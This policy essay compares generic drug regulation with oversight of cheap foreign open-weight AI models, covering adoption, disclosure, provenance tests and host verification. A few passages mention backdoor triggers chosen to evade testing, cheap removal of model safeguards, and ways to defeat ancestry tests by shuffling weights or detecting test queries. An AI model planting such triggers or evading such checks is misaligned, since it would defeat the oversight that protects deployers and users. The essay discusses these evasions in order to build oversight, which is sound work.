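# Overseeing cheap foreign AI models: lessons from generic drug regulation

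## Cheap generic drugs and cheap AI models from abroad

A generic drug is a copy of a medicine whose patent has expired. To get it approved, the maker must prove that it matches the original but does not have to repeat the clinical trials that showed the original to be safe and effective. About nine in ten prescriptions in the United States are filled with generics. Most of the pills come from abroad, mainly from India. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves drugs, inspects factories and can stop imports, but it has struggled for decades to monitor foreign plants.

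Businesses now buy some of their AI models in a similar way. These imported models are developed abroad and used domestically, whether businesses download them or access them over the internet. They are cheap, mostly Chinese and often free to download. No importing government can inspect the developer's offices to check how it built the model. Whoever oversees this trade will need to find out which models are in use, decide which to admit, test them, watch for harm and withdraw the bad ones. Drug regulators have done all of this for a long time, with mixed results. How much of their experience applies to AI models depends on how similar the two trades are.

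### Where generic drugs come from

The maker of a generic drug relies on the brand-name company's clinical data, but must still prove to the FDA that its factory can make the approved product consistently. The pill may differ from the original in colour, packaging and inactive ingredients. Once the FDA has approved it, a pharmacist can substitute it for the brand or another company's generic without a new prescription.

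Marta Wosińska, a health economist, maps where these drugs are made in Brookings' *When cheap becomes fragile* (2026), which she adapted from her testimony to a Senate committee. American retail and mail pharmacies dispensed more than 187 billion generic pills in 2024. India made 61% of them, at 179 sites, and the United States made 22%. Much of the American share is opioids, attention-deficit drugs and other controlled substances, which federal rules require companies to make domestically. China made only 3.5% of the finished pills, less than Europe.

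China matters more at earlier stages of the supply chain. It has 148 sites making active ingredients, the substances that produce a medicine's effect, and it dominates the supply of the starting materials, solvents and other chemicals used to make them. A pill from an Indian factory can therefore be made from Chinese chemicals. Production of injectable drugs has moved abroad less because they are harder to make and more expensive to ship. India supplies about 21% of generic injectables and China about 12%.

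Production moved to Asia because labour and capital cost less there and some governments added subsidies. Wosińska estimates that bringing all of it back would take hundreds of billions of dollars in construction, followed by continuing support.

### How price pressure reaches the factory

Wosińska's Brookings testimony also gives the fullest account of why low prices can damage quality, starting with how insurers pay. An insurer typically sets one maximum payment for a given generic, whoever made it, so a pharmacy earns more by buying the cheapest version. A hospital often receives a single bundled payment for a patient's whole stay, so it also gains from buying cheaper supplies. Neither doctors nor patients can judge a pill's quality by looking at it, so nobody in the supply chain has a reason to pay a careful manufacturer more.

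The buyers are also few and large. Four buying groups account for more than 90% of generic volume, and the top three hospital purchasing organisations represent over 80% of hospital beds. Most generic prices fell by 10% to 15% a year in 2017 and 2018, and were still falling by 5% to 10% a year around 2021. Many top-selling generics now cost a pharmacy less than $1.50 for a month's supply.

On this account, low prices cause harm in combination with erratic orders. Manufacturers sign long-term contracts, but these often require them to match any discount an outside rival offers, sometimes weekly, without knowing how much they will sell at the new price. Raw materials and production slots take months to arrange, so a company must either make a large, efficient batch and risk not selling it, or make small batches at a higher cost per pill. A production line for a branded drug may run the same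 product for several years, while a generic line may switch among 20 to 30 products in one year, with runs of three to ten days once competitors have arrived. A botched changeover can leave traces of one drug in the next.

Then the company looks for savings. The FDA's rules on good manufacturing practice, which govern how a firm must make, check and document each batch, require a quality unit to oversee production. Cutting that unit is a tempting way to save money. Firms reduce its staff, weaken its independence or let the same people handle both production and quality, and run fewer audits and investigations. Whether to release a doubtful batch is often a judgement call, and the cost of discarding it strongly influences that decision when the drug has almost no margin.

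The threat of punishment is weaker than it looks. Manufacturers know that the FDA tends to make exceptions to its rules to avoid a shortage when the offending factory supplies a large share of a drug that patients need.

The evidence for this chain is good, though stronger for some links than others. Manufacturing quality problems caused 56% of shortages in 2011, 62% between 2013 and 2017, and 46% in 2022. Shortages affect 11% of drugs priced under $1, compared with 1% of those priced at $500 or more. FDA inspectors keep citing overseas and generic plants for the failings that the theory predicts, such as quality units without authority and unreliable records. None of this evidence measures how many bad pills patients swallow, and a shortage often means that somebody caught the problem in time.

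The generic industry gives a much more favorable account. Its trade body, the Association for Accessible Medicines, says in its *Quality Position Statement* that generics must meet the same FDA standards as brand-name drugs, wherever they are made, and that those standards include several overlapping safeguards. It calls the release of a defective product "a relatively rare occurrence" and cites the FDA to say that a breach of manufacturing rules does not necessarily mean the drug is defective. Generics also save a lot of money. They fill more than nine in ten prescriptions but account for 12% of prescription spending.

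Most of that is true, and Wosińska agrees that the standards are the same, but disagrees with AAM about whether companies meet them when profit margins vanish and inspections are rare. AAM describes the rules and its members' commitment but gives no defect rate, so "relatively rare" is hard to check. Its point about rule breaches is fair, though. A regulator that treats every paperwork failure as if it made a drug poisonous will cause shortages that hurt more people than the failure would have.

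### Open-weight models, hosts and distillation

In the AI trade, the product is a language model's weights, the numbers, fixed by training, that determine what it outputs for a given input. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, call a model open-weight if anyone is free to download, use and modify its weights. Developers rarely publish the training data and code as well, so a company that downloads the weights has the complete product but little record of how the developer made it.

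A deployer, meaning an organisation that builds such a model into its own product or operations, can run the weights on its own computers. It can also pay a host, a company that runs the model and sells access, or send its requests to the developer's own service, which for a Chinese model may mean sending data to China. Michigan Public's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026) reported that some American users run the models themselves but that many go through hosts, to keep user data in the United States.

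The route matters for oversight because it determines who can change the model. Only the owner of a downloaded copy can alter it, and the developer can neither update it nor take it back, whereas a company that offers a model as a service can change it overnight. In September 2026 DeepSeek, one of the best-known Chinese developers, announced that from the 14th it would answer every request for its V4 Pro model with a different one, V4.1 Flash, until a new Pro model arrived (DeepSeek, 2026). DeepSeek gave notice and said the replacement was better, but a customer that had spent the summer testing V4 Pro through the service was now using a model it had not tested.

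Developers can make a model cheaply through distillation, which means training it on the outputs of a stronger model. This is a little like making a generic drug, since both save money by relying on another company's expensive work. But a generic maker does so under a statute and must then prove that its copy matches the original. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, says that federal investigations found major Chinese developers using fraudulent accounts and proxy networks to harvest outputs from American models. Whether or not the distillation is legal, the resulting model acquires some of the stronger model's abilities, and nobody certifies which ones.

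### What the models cost and who uses them

Developers charge by the token, a unit of text about the size of a word or punctuation mark, with separate rates for input and output. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists one of the strongest American models at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list gives the same rates for GPT-6.2 Astra. TechNode's *DeepSeek formally launches V4.1 Flash, routes V4 Pro requests to Flash* (2026) reported off-peak rates of 1 yuan and 4 yuan for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, or about 14 and 57 US cents at seven yuan to the dollar. Even at DeepSeek's peak rates, which are double, the American flagships cost roughly 30 times as much per token.

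| Model | Price source | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | $8.00 | $40.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | $8.00 | $40.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | $2.00 | $10.00 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, off-peak | TechNode | about $0.14 | about $0.57 |
| GPT-6 Luna, discounted tier | OpenAI | $0.05 | $0.25 |

The last row shows that the cheaper model is not always Chinese, since OpenAI sells a small model for less than DeepSeek charges. Claims about the price gap usually compare Chinese models with the top American ones. For example, Quartz (2026) relayed an OpenRouter analyst's remark to CNBC that Chinese models are 60% to 90% cheaper.

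Open weights also let other companies undercut the developer. The *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* page of Doubleword, an independent host, lists that slightly older model at 9 cents for input and 18 cents for output. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* page had listed the same model at 22 and 66 cents off-peak. This is similar to several factories selling the same molecule, except that the host did not have to pay to develop the model.

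Adoption is much harder to measure than price because nobody keeps a register of where downloaded models end up. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. By March 2026, the Chinese models had 1.15 billion cumulative downloads, compared with 723 million for the American ones. In February, 70% of new derivative models (those made by further training or altering an existing model) were based on a Chinese model. Download counts can both overstate and understate use. They overstate it when automated software repeatedly downloads small models, and about three quarters of the downloads were of models with fewer than 10 billion weights, which are small by current standards. They understate it when, for example, a bank downloads a model once and runs it for a million customers.

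Another source is OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers reach models from many companies. Chinese models handled 111 trillion of its 210 trillion tokens, or 53%, in the week that ended on 22 November 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). Press figures for American companies alone differ somewhat, but both show the Chinese share rising very fast. Quartz put it above 30% in every week from early February, with a peak of 46%, up from 4.5% in the first half of 2025. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter*, citing Bloomberg, put it at about 60% by the summer.

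OpenRouter's customers are people who shop around, though, and a firm with a direct contract with OpenAI or Anthropic may never appear in its data. Token counts are also an imperfect measure of use, because software agents reread their own work dozens or even hundreds of times to finish one task. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) attributes 79% of the tokens in November to these agents. The ranking changes when it is based on spending instead. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had about 12% of OpenRouter's tokens but roughly half of the spending.

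Research papers provide an independent check on how widely Chinese models are used. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reports that 44% of the papers that relied on a single model family in 2026 used an open-weight one, and Chinese families made up 60.5% of that use. A little over a quarter of such papers therefore used a Chinese open-weight model. Together, the figures show that Chinese models are widely used and probably lead among open-weight models, but they don't measure what share of American businesses depend on one.

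### The link between price and quality is a conjecture for AI

The link between low prices and weak quality control is documented for drugs but only conjectured for AI models. Nobody has shown that cheap models have more hidden faults than expensive ones, or that price competition makes developers skimp on safety work.

The mechanism may not fully apply to AI models. A drug company under price pressure has to keep making the product, and it can save a little on every batch. A model's weights are finished on the day of release, so a later price collapse doesn't change their quality. It would instead reduce revenue for hosts, who might save money by running a compressed version, and cut what the developer spends on its next model.

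Buyers of AI models can also judge some of the quality for themselves. A programmer soon notices whether a model's code runs, whereas a patient with high blood pressure cannot tell a weak pill from a sound one. No pharmacy pays a lot more for a better-made generic, but Anthropic's share of spending on OpenRouter suggests that many AI customers do so for a model they think is better.

Low prices also have other explanations. DeepSeek credits its model design. V4.1 Flash has 552 billion weights but saves computing by using only 8 billion of them on each input token and 16 billion on each output token. The House Homeland Security Committee instead stresses state money, saying that leading Chinese developers sustain heavy losses with help from government funds and subsidised computing. The committee wants an American alternative, and its argument reflects that. Subsidies and clever engineering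 could easily both be lowering prices, but a buyer could learn little about safety from either.

The conjecture is most plausible for qualities that a buyer cannot see. Suppose one developer spends months checking its training data for tampering and a rival does not. Their models may score the same on coding tests and appear on the same host's price list, so the careful developer earns nothing extra for the work. This is Wosińska's incentive problem. We don't know whether it has changed how any developer behaves.

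### Where the comparison breaks

A regulator can check whether a generic delivers the same drug into the blood as the original, but an imported AI model has no original to match. Even a model distilled from another has its own abilities and faults, so calling an imported model "as good as the American model" can only mean that it does as well on some set of tests.

Drug manufacturing rules exist largely because each new batch could be defective. An AI model's weights, by contrast, are a file that can be copied exactly, so a test result for one faithful copy holds for all of them as long as they run under the same conditions. This makes oversight easier, up to a point, but it also means that any fault in the file is present in every copy.

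Models can also be copied with no practical limit. The FDA is lenient with drug factories because it fears that closing one would cut the supply of pills. A model that companies have already downloaded cannot run short, so a regulator should have less reason to excuse a bad one. The regulator would still face some pressure to be lenient, since replacing a model inside a company's products can take months of work, according to the House Homeland Security Committee.

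Users routinely alter open-weight models after delivery, which is a large part of the models' appeal, whereas people who buy a tablet don't reformulate it. The committee describes users adapting models, renaming them and putting them into other products without disclosing the origin. It says that stripping the safeguards from one powerful Chinese model costs a few thousand dollars in computing. An approval of the original model would therefore be little evidence about altered versions.

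The weights also don't pass through customs. FDA staff can hold a drug shipment at a port, but users download a model over an ordinary internet connection, perhaps from a server already in the country.

Drug contamination mostly comes from carelessness or cost-cutting, with some fraud for profit. But one worry about an imported model is that someone may have deliberately planted a hidden trigger, an input that makes the model behave badly although it otherwise behaves normally. Sampling works on accidental defects because nobody has designed them to escape it, whereas a saboteur can choose a trigger that testers are unlikely to type.

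Finally, a model can work as its maker intended and still do harm if its owner uses it against other people. In the autumn of 2026 an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. Better quality control at the developer would not have helped, since a more reliable model would have served the attacker just as well. Drug law deals with this kind of danger mainly through separate rules on controlled substances, which are also why so many of America's remaining pill factories make opioids.

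## Finding out which foreign models are in use

A drug regulator can't inspect a factory it doesn't know about, so American law requires every plant that makes medicines for the American market, at home or abroad, to register with the FDA each year and list the drugs it makes for that market. Each product has a National Drug Code, a number that identifies the company, the product and the package. A foreign plant must also name an agent in the United States whom the FDA can contact. Registration does not mean that the FDA has approved the plant, or even visited it.

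### How the FDA lost count of foreign plants

For many years the list was unreliable. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2008 that two FDA databases gave very different counts of foreign plants. The registration database showed about 3,000 for the 2007 fiscal year, while import records showed about 6,800 plants offering drugs at the border. The registration database included plants that sent nothing to the United States, and the FDA did not routinely check the information plants gave it. The import records counted some plants more than once because of mistakes in the entries for individual shipments. Confusion of this kind led the FDA to miss inspecting a Chinese heparin plant, which it had mistaken for another with a similar name.

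Congress has since filled several gaps. A 2012 law required each plant to have a unique identifying number. In 2019 Janet Woodcock, who then ran the FDA's drug centre, told Congress that the agency knew the location of the plants making active ingredients, but not how much China was producing or how much of it entered the American market. A 2020 law therefore requires companies to report yearly quantities. Another, passed in December 2022, made clear that a foreign plant must register even if a second foreign plant processes its output before it is exported to the United States. That covers, for example, a Chinese ingredient maker that sells only to Indian pill factories.

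Registration covers plants and products. Congress passed the Drug Supply Chain Security Act in 2013 to track individual packages. The act requires most prescription drug packages to carry a barcode with the product code, serial number, lot number and expiry date. Each company that sells the package on must pass this information electronically to the next buyer, so investigators who find a suspect bottle can trace it back through the wholesalers to the manufacturer. The industry had ten years to prepare but missed the November 2023 deadline. The FDA then granted a series of extensions, with the one for the smallest pharmacies set to run until 27 November 2026.

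Drug tracing starts with the finished package. The barcode doesn't show who made the active ingredient, and the label may name only a distributor. Tracing is weakest where one company makes its own product from another's, and the same is true of AI models.

### Three American companies and their Chinese models

No American agency keeps a similar list of AI models. The best substitute so far is an investigation by two House committees, which published their findings on 20 November 2026. The investigation began in April and covered where the models come from, how they are trained and how companies acquire them, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026). The committees first wrote to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which develops the Cursor coding platform, and added the delivery company DoorDash in July.

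The companies supplied documents, written answers and briefings, and the investigators also reviewed internal evaluation records. According to the House Committee on Homeland Security, the investigators received classified briefings, consulted AI developers and security executives, and held closed-door roundtables with agencies, industry and academics. These sources gave them details that aren't in any public database, but most of what they learned about use came from the users themselves. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that the committees call the three companies "illustrative, not exhaustive", so their findings can't show how common such use is.

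Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, on the computers of service providers in the United States. One version powers an assistant that handles roughly 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Another summarises about 250,000 customer support cases and calls a day. Airbnb told Reuters that its AI activity "runs overwhelmingly on US-origin models" and that it uses only a few Chinese ones, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. The usage figures are consistent with that statement, because 80,000 exchanges a day could be a small part of what a company that size does with AI.

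DoorDash reported much wider experimentation. Its engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers. The company had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families, counting only use it considered "non-trivial", by which it meant that the computing had cost $5,000 or more. That threshold could miss heavy use, because low cost is one of these models' main attractions. A small model could process a great many customer messages for less than $5,000. A family can also include several sizes and versions, so 25 families may mean considerably more than 25 models.

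Cursor is the hardest case for an overseer because the Chinese model was inside a product with an American name. Anysphere built Composer 2, its flagship model, on a base model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. The committees say this became public only after an independent developer identified the base model. Anysphere's technical report names it as Kimi K2.5 and describes further training on code, according to Constantin (2026), in *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds*. A business that bought Cursor and checked its own supplier list would have found Anysphere but not Moonshot.

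### Why spending figures miss free downloads

Unlike imports of physical products, the use of free foreign AI models can't be measured by what people pay for them. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb and DoorDash both said they had neither signed a contract with the Chinese developers nor paid them any money. A company that downloads free weights spends its money on computing, either by buying its own machines or by renting them from an American provider. Its accounts would show an American technology purchase and no payments to China, however much it used the model.

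Downloads leave a record, and the committees say that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from the leading repository over the preceding year. But download counts are weak evidence of use. Cursor's customers never downloaded Kimi, so even a complete record of their downloads would not have shown their use of it.

### Declarations by companies and records from hosts

The committees' main answer is an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models behind a product and where they came from. It is one of 12 recommendations in their report, alongside a standard for recording models' origins (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). The idea comes from software, where a bill of materials lists a program's components so that a company can check whether it is affected when someone finds a flaw in one of them.

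For an AI product, a useful entry would give the base model, its version and developer, any further training, and who did that training. It could also include a hash, a short code computed from the file of weights. Identical files have the same hash, so a buyer could confirm that it had received the listed model. Changing even one weight produces a completely different hash, so a hash cannot show which model a derivative came from, and the derivative's maker has to declare it.

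A mandatory bill of materials would probably have worked in the Cursor case. Anysphere knew which model it had started from, and customers would have seen Kimi K2.5 listed on the day of release. But the method depends on every company in the supply chain making honest entries. If one company leaves out a base model, every product built on that company's model inherits the omission, and nobody further along has a reason to notice. The FDA had the same problem with a register that plants filled in themselves, though it at least had import records to check the register against.

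Congress has also considered a voluntary approach. The House Science Committee voted 35–0 for the READ AI Models Act, under which NIST, the federal standards agency, would run a pilot programme to develop documentation templates for AI models. Common templates would make honest declarations easier to compare, but voluntary ones would not have obliged Anysphere to mention Moonshot.

In November 2026, the Trump administration was considering a blunter approach, which was to make American companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Three people told Reuters that the Treasury Department and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had discussed the idea. The story, which the Jerusalem Post carried on 18 November, described the plan as a "name and shame" effort to discourage use without new restrictions. It said it was unclear whether the idea was gaining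 support or would become a formal rule.

If "use" included building a product on a Chinese model, such a rule would have required Anysphere to disclose on its website that Cursor used one. Cursor's business customers were also using a Chinese-derived model, but they could not have known this before the base model's identity became public, and a company can disclose only what its suppliers have told it. The website rule would therefore need something like a bill of materials from suppliers. Otherwise, it would mostly catch companies such as Airbnb that choose and customise the models themselves.

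Hosting providers could independently check what companies declare. A provider knows which weights it has loaded, which customer is using them and how many tokens they process, because it needs most of this for billing. These records would resemble those drug wholesalers keep, and would measure use far better than download counts do. In Airbnb's case, the providers that run its Qwen models could have confirmed the company's figures.

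Hosts' records might have shown that Composer 2 was built on Kimi K2.5, depending on where Anysphere did its work. A host that supplied Kimi K2.5 for further training would have had a record of the connection. A host that received only the finished weights would have seen a file called Composer 2, and if Anysphere had used its own machines, no host would have had a record. These records also contain commercially sensitive information about customers, so requiring hosts to keep them and produce them only during an investigation seems easier to defend than requiring routine reports.

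### Statistical tests of a model's ancestry

Declarations and records can be wrong, but a model's weights contain traces of its origin. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents tests that use these traces. Training starts from random weights, and developers who start separately get different ones. The null hypothesis is that two models were trained from independent random starting weights. The test gives a p-value, the probability of a resemblance at least this strong if that hypothesis were true. A tiny p-value is therefore strong evidence of shared ancestry.

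The tests examine hidden units, the thousands of small calculating elements in each layer of a model. Their order is arbitrary, because swapping two units along with their connections doesn't change the model's output. But anyone who starts from an existing model inherits its order, and ordinary training doesn't shuffle it. The test pairs up the units of the two models by similarity, comparing either their weights or their responses to the same inputs. It then measures how closely the pairing follows the original order:

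r = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (h(h² − 1))

Here h is the number of hidden units in the layer, and dᵢ is the difference between the positions of unit i and its partner. If every unit pairs with the one in the same position, all the differences are zero and r is 1. For unrelated models the pairing is effectively random, so r is close to 0. The test converts r into a p-value for each layer. It then combines the layers using Fisher's method, a standard technique that adds up the logarithms of the p-values, so weak resemblances in many layers can amount to very strong evidence.

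Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs of 21 open-weight models that share the same design and have a publicly known ancestry. The tests identified all 69 related pairs. For the related pairs whose results were printed individually, the p-values were below 10⁻³⁰⁷, too small for a computer's standard number format.

The auditor can choose the false-alarm rate, provided that the test's assumptions about training hold. With a threshold of one in a million, an auditor who compared a suspect model with 1,000 unrelated models would expect 0.001 false alarms. The researchers also tested whether similarity alone would cause false alarms by training two models of the same design on the same data from different random starts. The lowest of the 16 p-values they report for that pair was 0.027, about what chance would produce.

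Further training did little to hide a model's origin. Llemma, a descendant of Meta's Llama 2, had been trained on another 750 billion tokens, 37.5% as many as Llama 2 itself. The test still linked it to Llama 2, with a p-value too small to represent. The tests also confirmed that a leaked model from the French developer Mistral came from Llama 2. The extra training on code that Anysphere gave Kimi K2.5 would therefore probably not defeat this kind of test, although the largest models in the study had 70 billion weights and some current Chinese models are several times bigger.

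However, somebody who wanted to hide a model's ancestry could easily shuffle its hidden units after training. This would leave the model's behavior unchanged but destroy the order that the test relies on. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second version that compares two sets of values within each layer. They conjecture that any shuffle that preserves the model's output moves both sets in the same way, so the test checks whether the pairings from the two sets agree instead of relying on the original order. It gave near-zero values for every related pair, and it still detected the relationship after the researchers replaced individual layers and retrained them from scratch. On the 141 unrelated pairs, its results were spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, as those of a valid test should be, but this is experimental evidence for its false-alarm rate, not a proof.

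The main obstacle to testing Cursor's model would have been access, because these tests need the weights of both models. Anyone can download Kimi's, but Composer 2 is proprietary. Anysphere, a host that held the weights, or a regulator with the power to demand them could have run the comparison. A positive result would show only that the two models were related, not whether one was built from the other or both came from a common ancestor. The tests also cannot detect that a model was distilled from another's outputs if its developer started from fresh random weights.

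Researchers are working on ways to test a model when they can see only the text it returns. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes a test of whether a suspect model's text is statistically independent of the original model's training run, with provable control over false positives. But the tester needs information about that training run, which for Kimi would have to come from Moonshot.

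*Stemma* (2026) fits the Cursor case better. Its tester needs only text replies from the suspect model, plus the original model's scores for possible next tokens, which anyone who can run an open-weight model can compute. An outsider with a Cursor subscription would have had roughly this access. But the method assumes that nobody has adapted the suspect model's interface to detect the test questions or alter the replies. That assumption might hold for a company that had simply not disclosed its base model, but it might not for one determined to conceal it.

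### Cost, stigma and the Chinese embassy's objection

A company can name a base model it chose itself at almost no cost. The expense comes from asking every software supplier which models its product uses, checking the answers, and repeating the process whenever a supplier changes models. DoorDash would have to track 25 model families, not counting models below its $5,000 threshold or those inside software it buys. Tracing drug packages took more than a decade to put in place, even though packages can carry barcodes. A sensible first rule might cover only large deployers and the companies that sell AI products to them, though it would miss many small users.

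*US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026), published in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, quoted industry experts who called the inquiry politically driven and warned of higher costs for American companies and consumers. The newspaper has an obvious interest in the matter, but a company that gave up a cheap model just to stay off a list would pay more without necessarily getting a safer one.

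The real weakness of the disclosure plan is that it would publicise where a model came from without any finding that the model was unsafe. Bot Mutiny read roughly the first 20 of the House report's 50 pages and found no allegation in them that any of the three companies had broken a law. Publicity may already be having an effect. Anysphere told the committees that it plans to explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", though it has not made a decision or set a timetable, and geopolitical risk is not a fault in the model. The administration's plan depends on labels changing what companies buy, and whether they do is a separate question.

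Drug registration avoids most of this stigma because it applies to plants in New Jersey as well as Hyderabad. An AI register could likewise record every base model, whatever its country of origin. Companies would have less reason to hide which model they use if all their competitors also had to register theirs. Such a register would also be more useful than one limited to foreign models, since an overseer may one day need to find every product built on a faulty American model. It would presumably appeal less to officials who want to discourage the use of Chinese models.

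The Chinese embassy in Washington told Reuters that Beijing opposes "politicizing" trade and technology issues, that doing so would stifle global AI progress, and that China would protect its companies' lawful rights. The statement doesn't address buyers' interest in knowing what they have bought. The objection has some force against a rule that singles out Chinese models to shame their users, but much less against a rule that requires every seller to name its base model.

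## Deciding what may enter the market

Before a generic drug can be sold, the FDA must approve it based on evidence the maker has to supply. No American law requires similar approval for an AI model. Whether one should depends a good deal on what a developer or host could prove.

### What a generic drug has to prove

The maker of a generic can file an abbreviated application instead of repeating the original drug's trials. Congress created this route in 1984 as part of a bargain, which the FDA's *Abbreviated New Drug Application (ANDA)* page summarises. In return, brand-name companies got some periods of exclusive sale, and extra patent time to make up for time lost to the government's review.

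A generic drug must generally have the same active ingredient, strength, dosage form and labelling as the original, according to *Abbreviated New Drug Application (ANDA) Approval Process* by John Ibrahim of the FDA. Its maker must also prove bioequivalence, meaning that the active ingredient reaches the blood at nearly the same rate and in nearly the same amount as it does from the original.

In the usual study, healthy adults take a single dose of each product on separate occasions, in random order. Researchers draw blood repeatedly to measure the drug's peak concentration and total exposure over time. The FDA's *Bioequivalence Studies With Pharmacokinetic Endpoints for Drugs Submitted Under an ANDA* (2026) says applicants must submit every study of the same formulation, including those that failed. Otherwise a firm could repeat the study until it passed by chance.

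The maker then divides the generic's average by the original's. According to an older FDA statistical document, *Guidance for Industry*, the 90% confidence interval for this ratio, roughly the range of true values that fit the data, should usually lie entirely between 80% and 125%. These limits are equally far from 100% on the logarithmic scale statisticians use for the calculation. Checking the interval against both limits amounts to running two one-sided tests, one to rule out a ratio below 80% and the other a ratio above 125%.

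### One product that passes and one that fails

The interval comes from this formula, in which R is the observed ratio, SE is the standard error of its logarithm, and t is a multiplier that depends on the number of volunteers:

interval = exp(ln R ± t × SE)

Here are two invented products:

| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 24 | 12 |
| Observed ratio, R | 90% | 95% |
| Standard error, SE | 0.05 | 0.11 |
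| Multiplier, t | 1.717 | 1.812 |
| 90% interval | 82.6% to 98.1% | 77.8% to 116.0% |
| Result | Passes | Fails |

Product B's average is closer to the original's, and its interval includes 100%, so an ordinary significance test would find no difference between Product B and the original. Product B still fails because its study is too small to rule out a true ratio of 78%. Product A passes even though it almost certainly delivers slightly less of the drug than the original does. To pass, a product needs data that rule out a large difference, and its maker has to pay for enough data to do so.

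GaBI Online's *Data publication may address generics misperceptions* explains that the whole confidence interval has to fit within the limits, not just the average, so generics can't differ from the original by 20%, as people often assume. It also describes an FDA review of 2,070 studies conducted between 1996 and 2007, in which the average difference was 4.35% for peak concentration and 3.56% for total exposure.

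### What the study leaves out

Blood levels in healthy adults are a stand-in for what happens to patients. In material for the public, the FDA acknowledges reports of people having trouble after switching products, and says it lacks the resources to run its own clinical studies of these reports and the authority to make the industry run them.

The bigger omission is that volunteers take only pills made before approval, while the company may go on making the drug for decades. It can change ingredient suppliers, replace machines or move to another plant. Major changes need the FDA's consent and sometimes a new bioequivalence study, but the agency normally learns of a change from the company. Nobody tests each new batch on volunteers, so the original result holds only while the factory keeps working as the application described, and the FDA needs inspectors to find out whether it does.

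### Whether two hosts run the same model

Although an imported model has no original to match, equivalence makes sense when several hosts sell access to the same open-weight model, because the published weights can serve as the reference product. Each host's service should then behave as those weights do.

Hosts have reasons to run a model differently from how its developer does. Quantization, which stores the weights with fewer digits, saves memory and money but can change the output. A host may also choose different settings for how randomly the model picks its words, introduce a software error, or serve a cheaper model under the same name.

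Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a statistical test that needs only the text a host returns. The auditor runs the published weights, sends the same prompts to the host, and collects about ten replies per prompt from each, since one reply proves little when the model picks words partly at random. The test then counts the positions at which two replies have the same character and computes:

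D = (average match between two reference replies) + (average match between two host replies) − 2 × (average match between a reference reply and a host reply)

If the host is running the reference model under the same settings, all three averages are about equal and D is close to zero. To find out how large D could get by chance, the auditor can draw both sets of replies from the reference model many times.

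In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues used the test on 31 endpoints, each of which was one host's version of one model. The endpoints belonged to nine companies selling four of Meta's Llama models. The researchers accepted either full or half numerical precision, and 11 endpoints still differed from Meta's weights. One host's version of a small Llama model was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. Each audit cost less than a dollar, and the researchers published their code so that others can repeat it. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, a host that passed every test.

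The test detects a difference but doesn't identify its cause, so that result can't show that a third of hosts are cheating, though people often read it that way.

### Moonshot's checks on its own vendors

Customers were blaming Moonshot AI's Kimi models for faults that appeared when other companies hosted them, so Moonshot had a commercial reason to look for causes. Its *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends 4,000 requests to each host and compares the replies with those from Moonshot's own service. It focuses on tool calls, the structured commands a model uses to run a search or a program.

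The main score, called F1, combines two proportions. Precision (P) is the share of the host's tool calls that the official service also made, and recall (R) is the share of the official service's calls that the host made:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Moonshot's official service does not perfectly match its own results from one run to the next. When the company reran the service for the K2 Thinking model, the average score was 76% and the lowest was 75.81%, so it set the pass mark at 73%. In November 2025 two hosts fell short, Novita with 72.22% and Chutes with 68.10%. An earlier Kimi model had a pass mark of 80%, and the host Nebius scored 50.6%. Nebius called tools 644 times, compared with 1,274 for the official service.

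A second measure is the share of calls that follow the required format. The host Groq scored 100% on format but failed on F1. Another host, Together, passed on F1, but only 72% of its calls had the right format. A regulator that published a single score would have hidden a fault at one of these hosts from businesses choosing between them.

Some of the faults were unintentional. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an attempt to reproduce Moonshot's results on vLLM, a popular program for running models. Part of the fix was to use Kimi versions with an updated chat template, the file that formats conversations for the model. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* likewise attributes a significant portion of the odd results to misused settings. Moonshot's newer verifier has six checks, including long mathematics problems that expose damage from quantization. A full run takes about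 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each. Moonshot plans to publish a leaderboard of hosts.

Moonshot's pass mark is the closest equivalent in AI to the 80% to 125% rule, because it is a tolerance based on the product's normal variation. But Moonshot applies it to a single score with no confidence interval. Novita missed by less than one point, and the published table doesn't show whether it would have passed on another day. Moonshot also sells access to Kimi, so it is grading its competitors, whereas the FDA does not let a brand-name company decide whether a generic is good enough.

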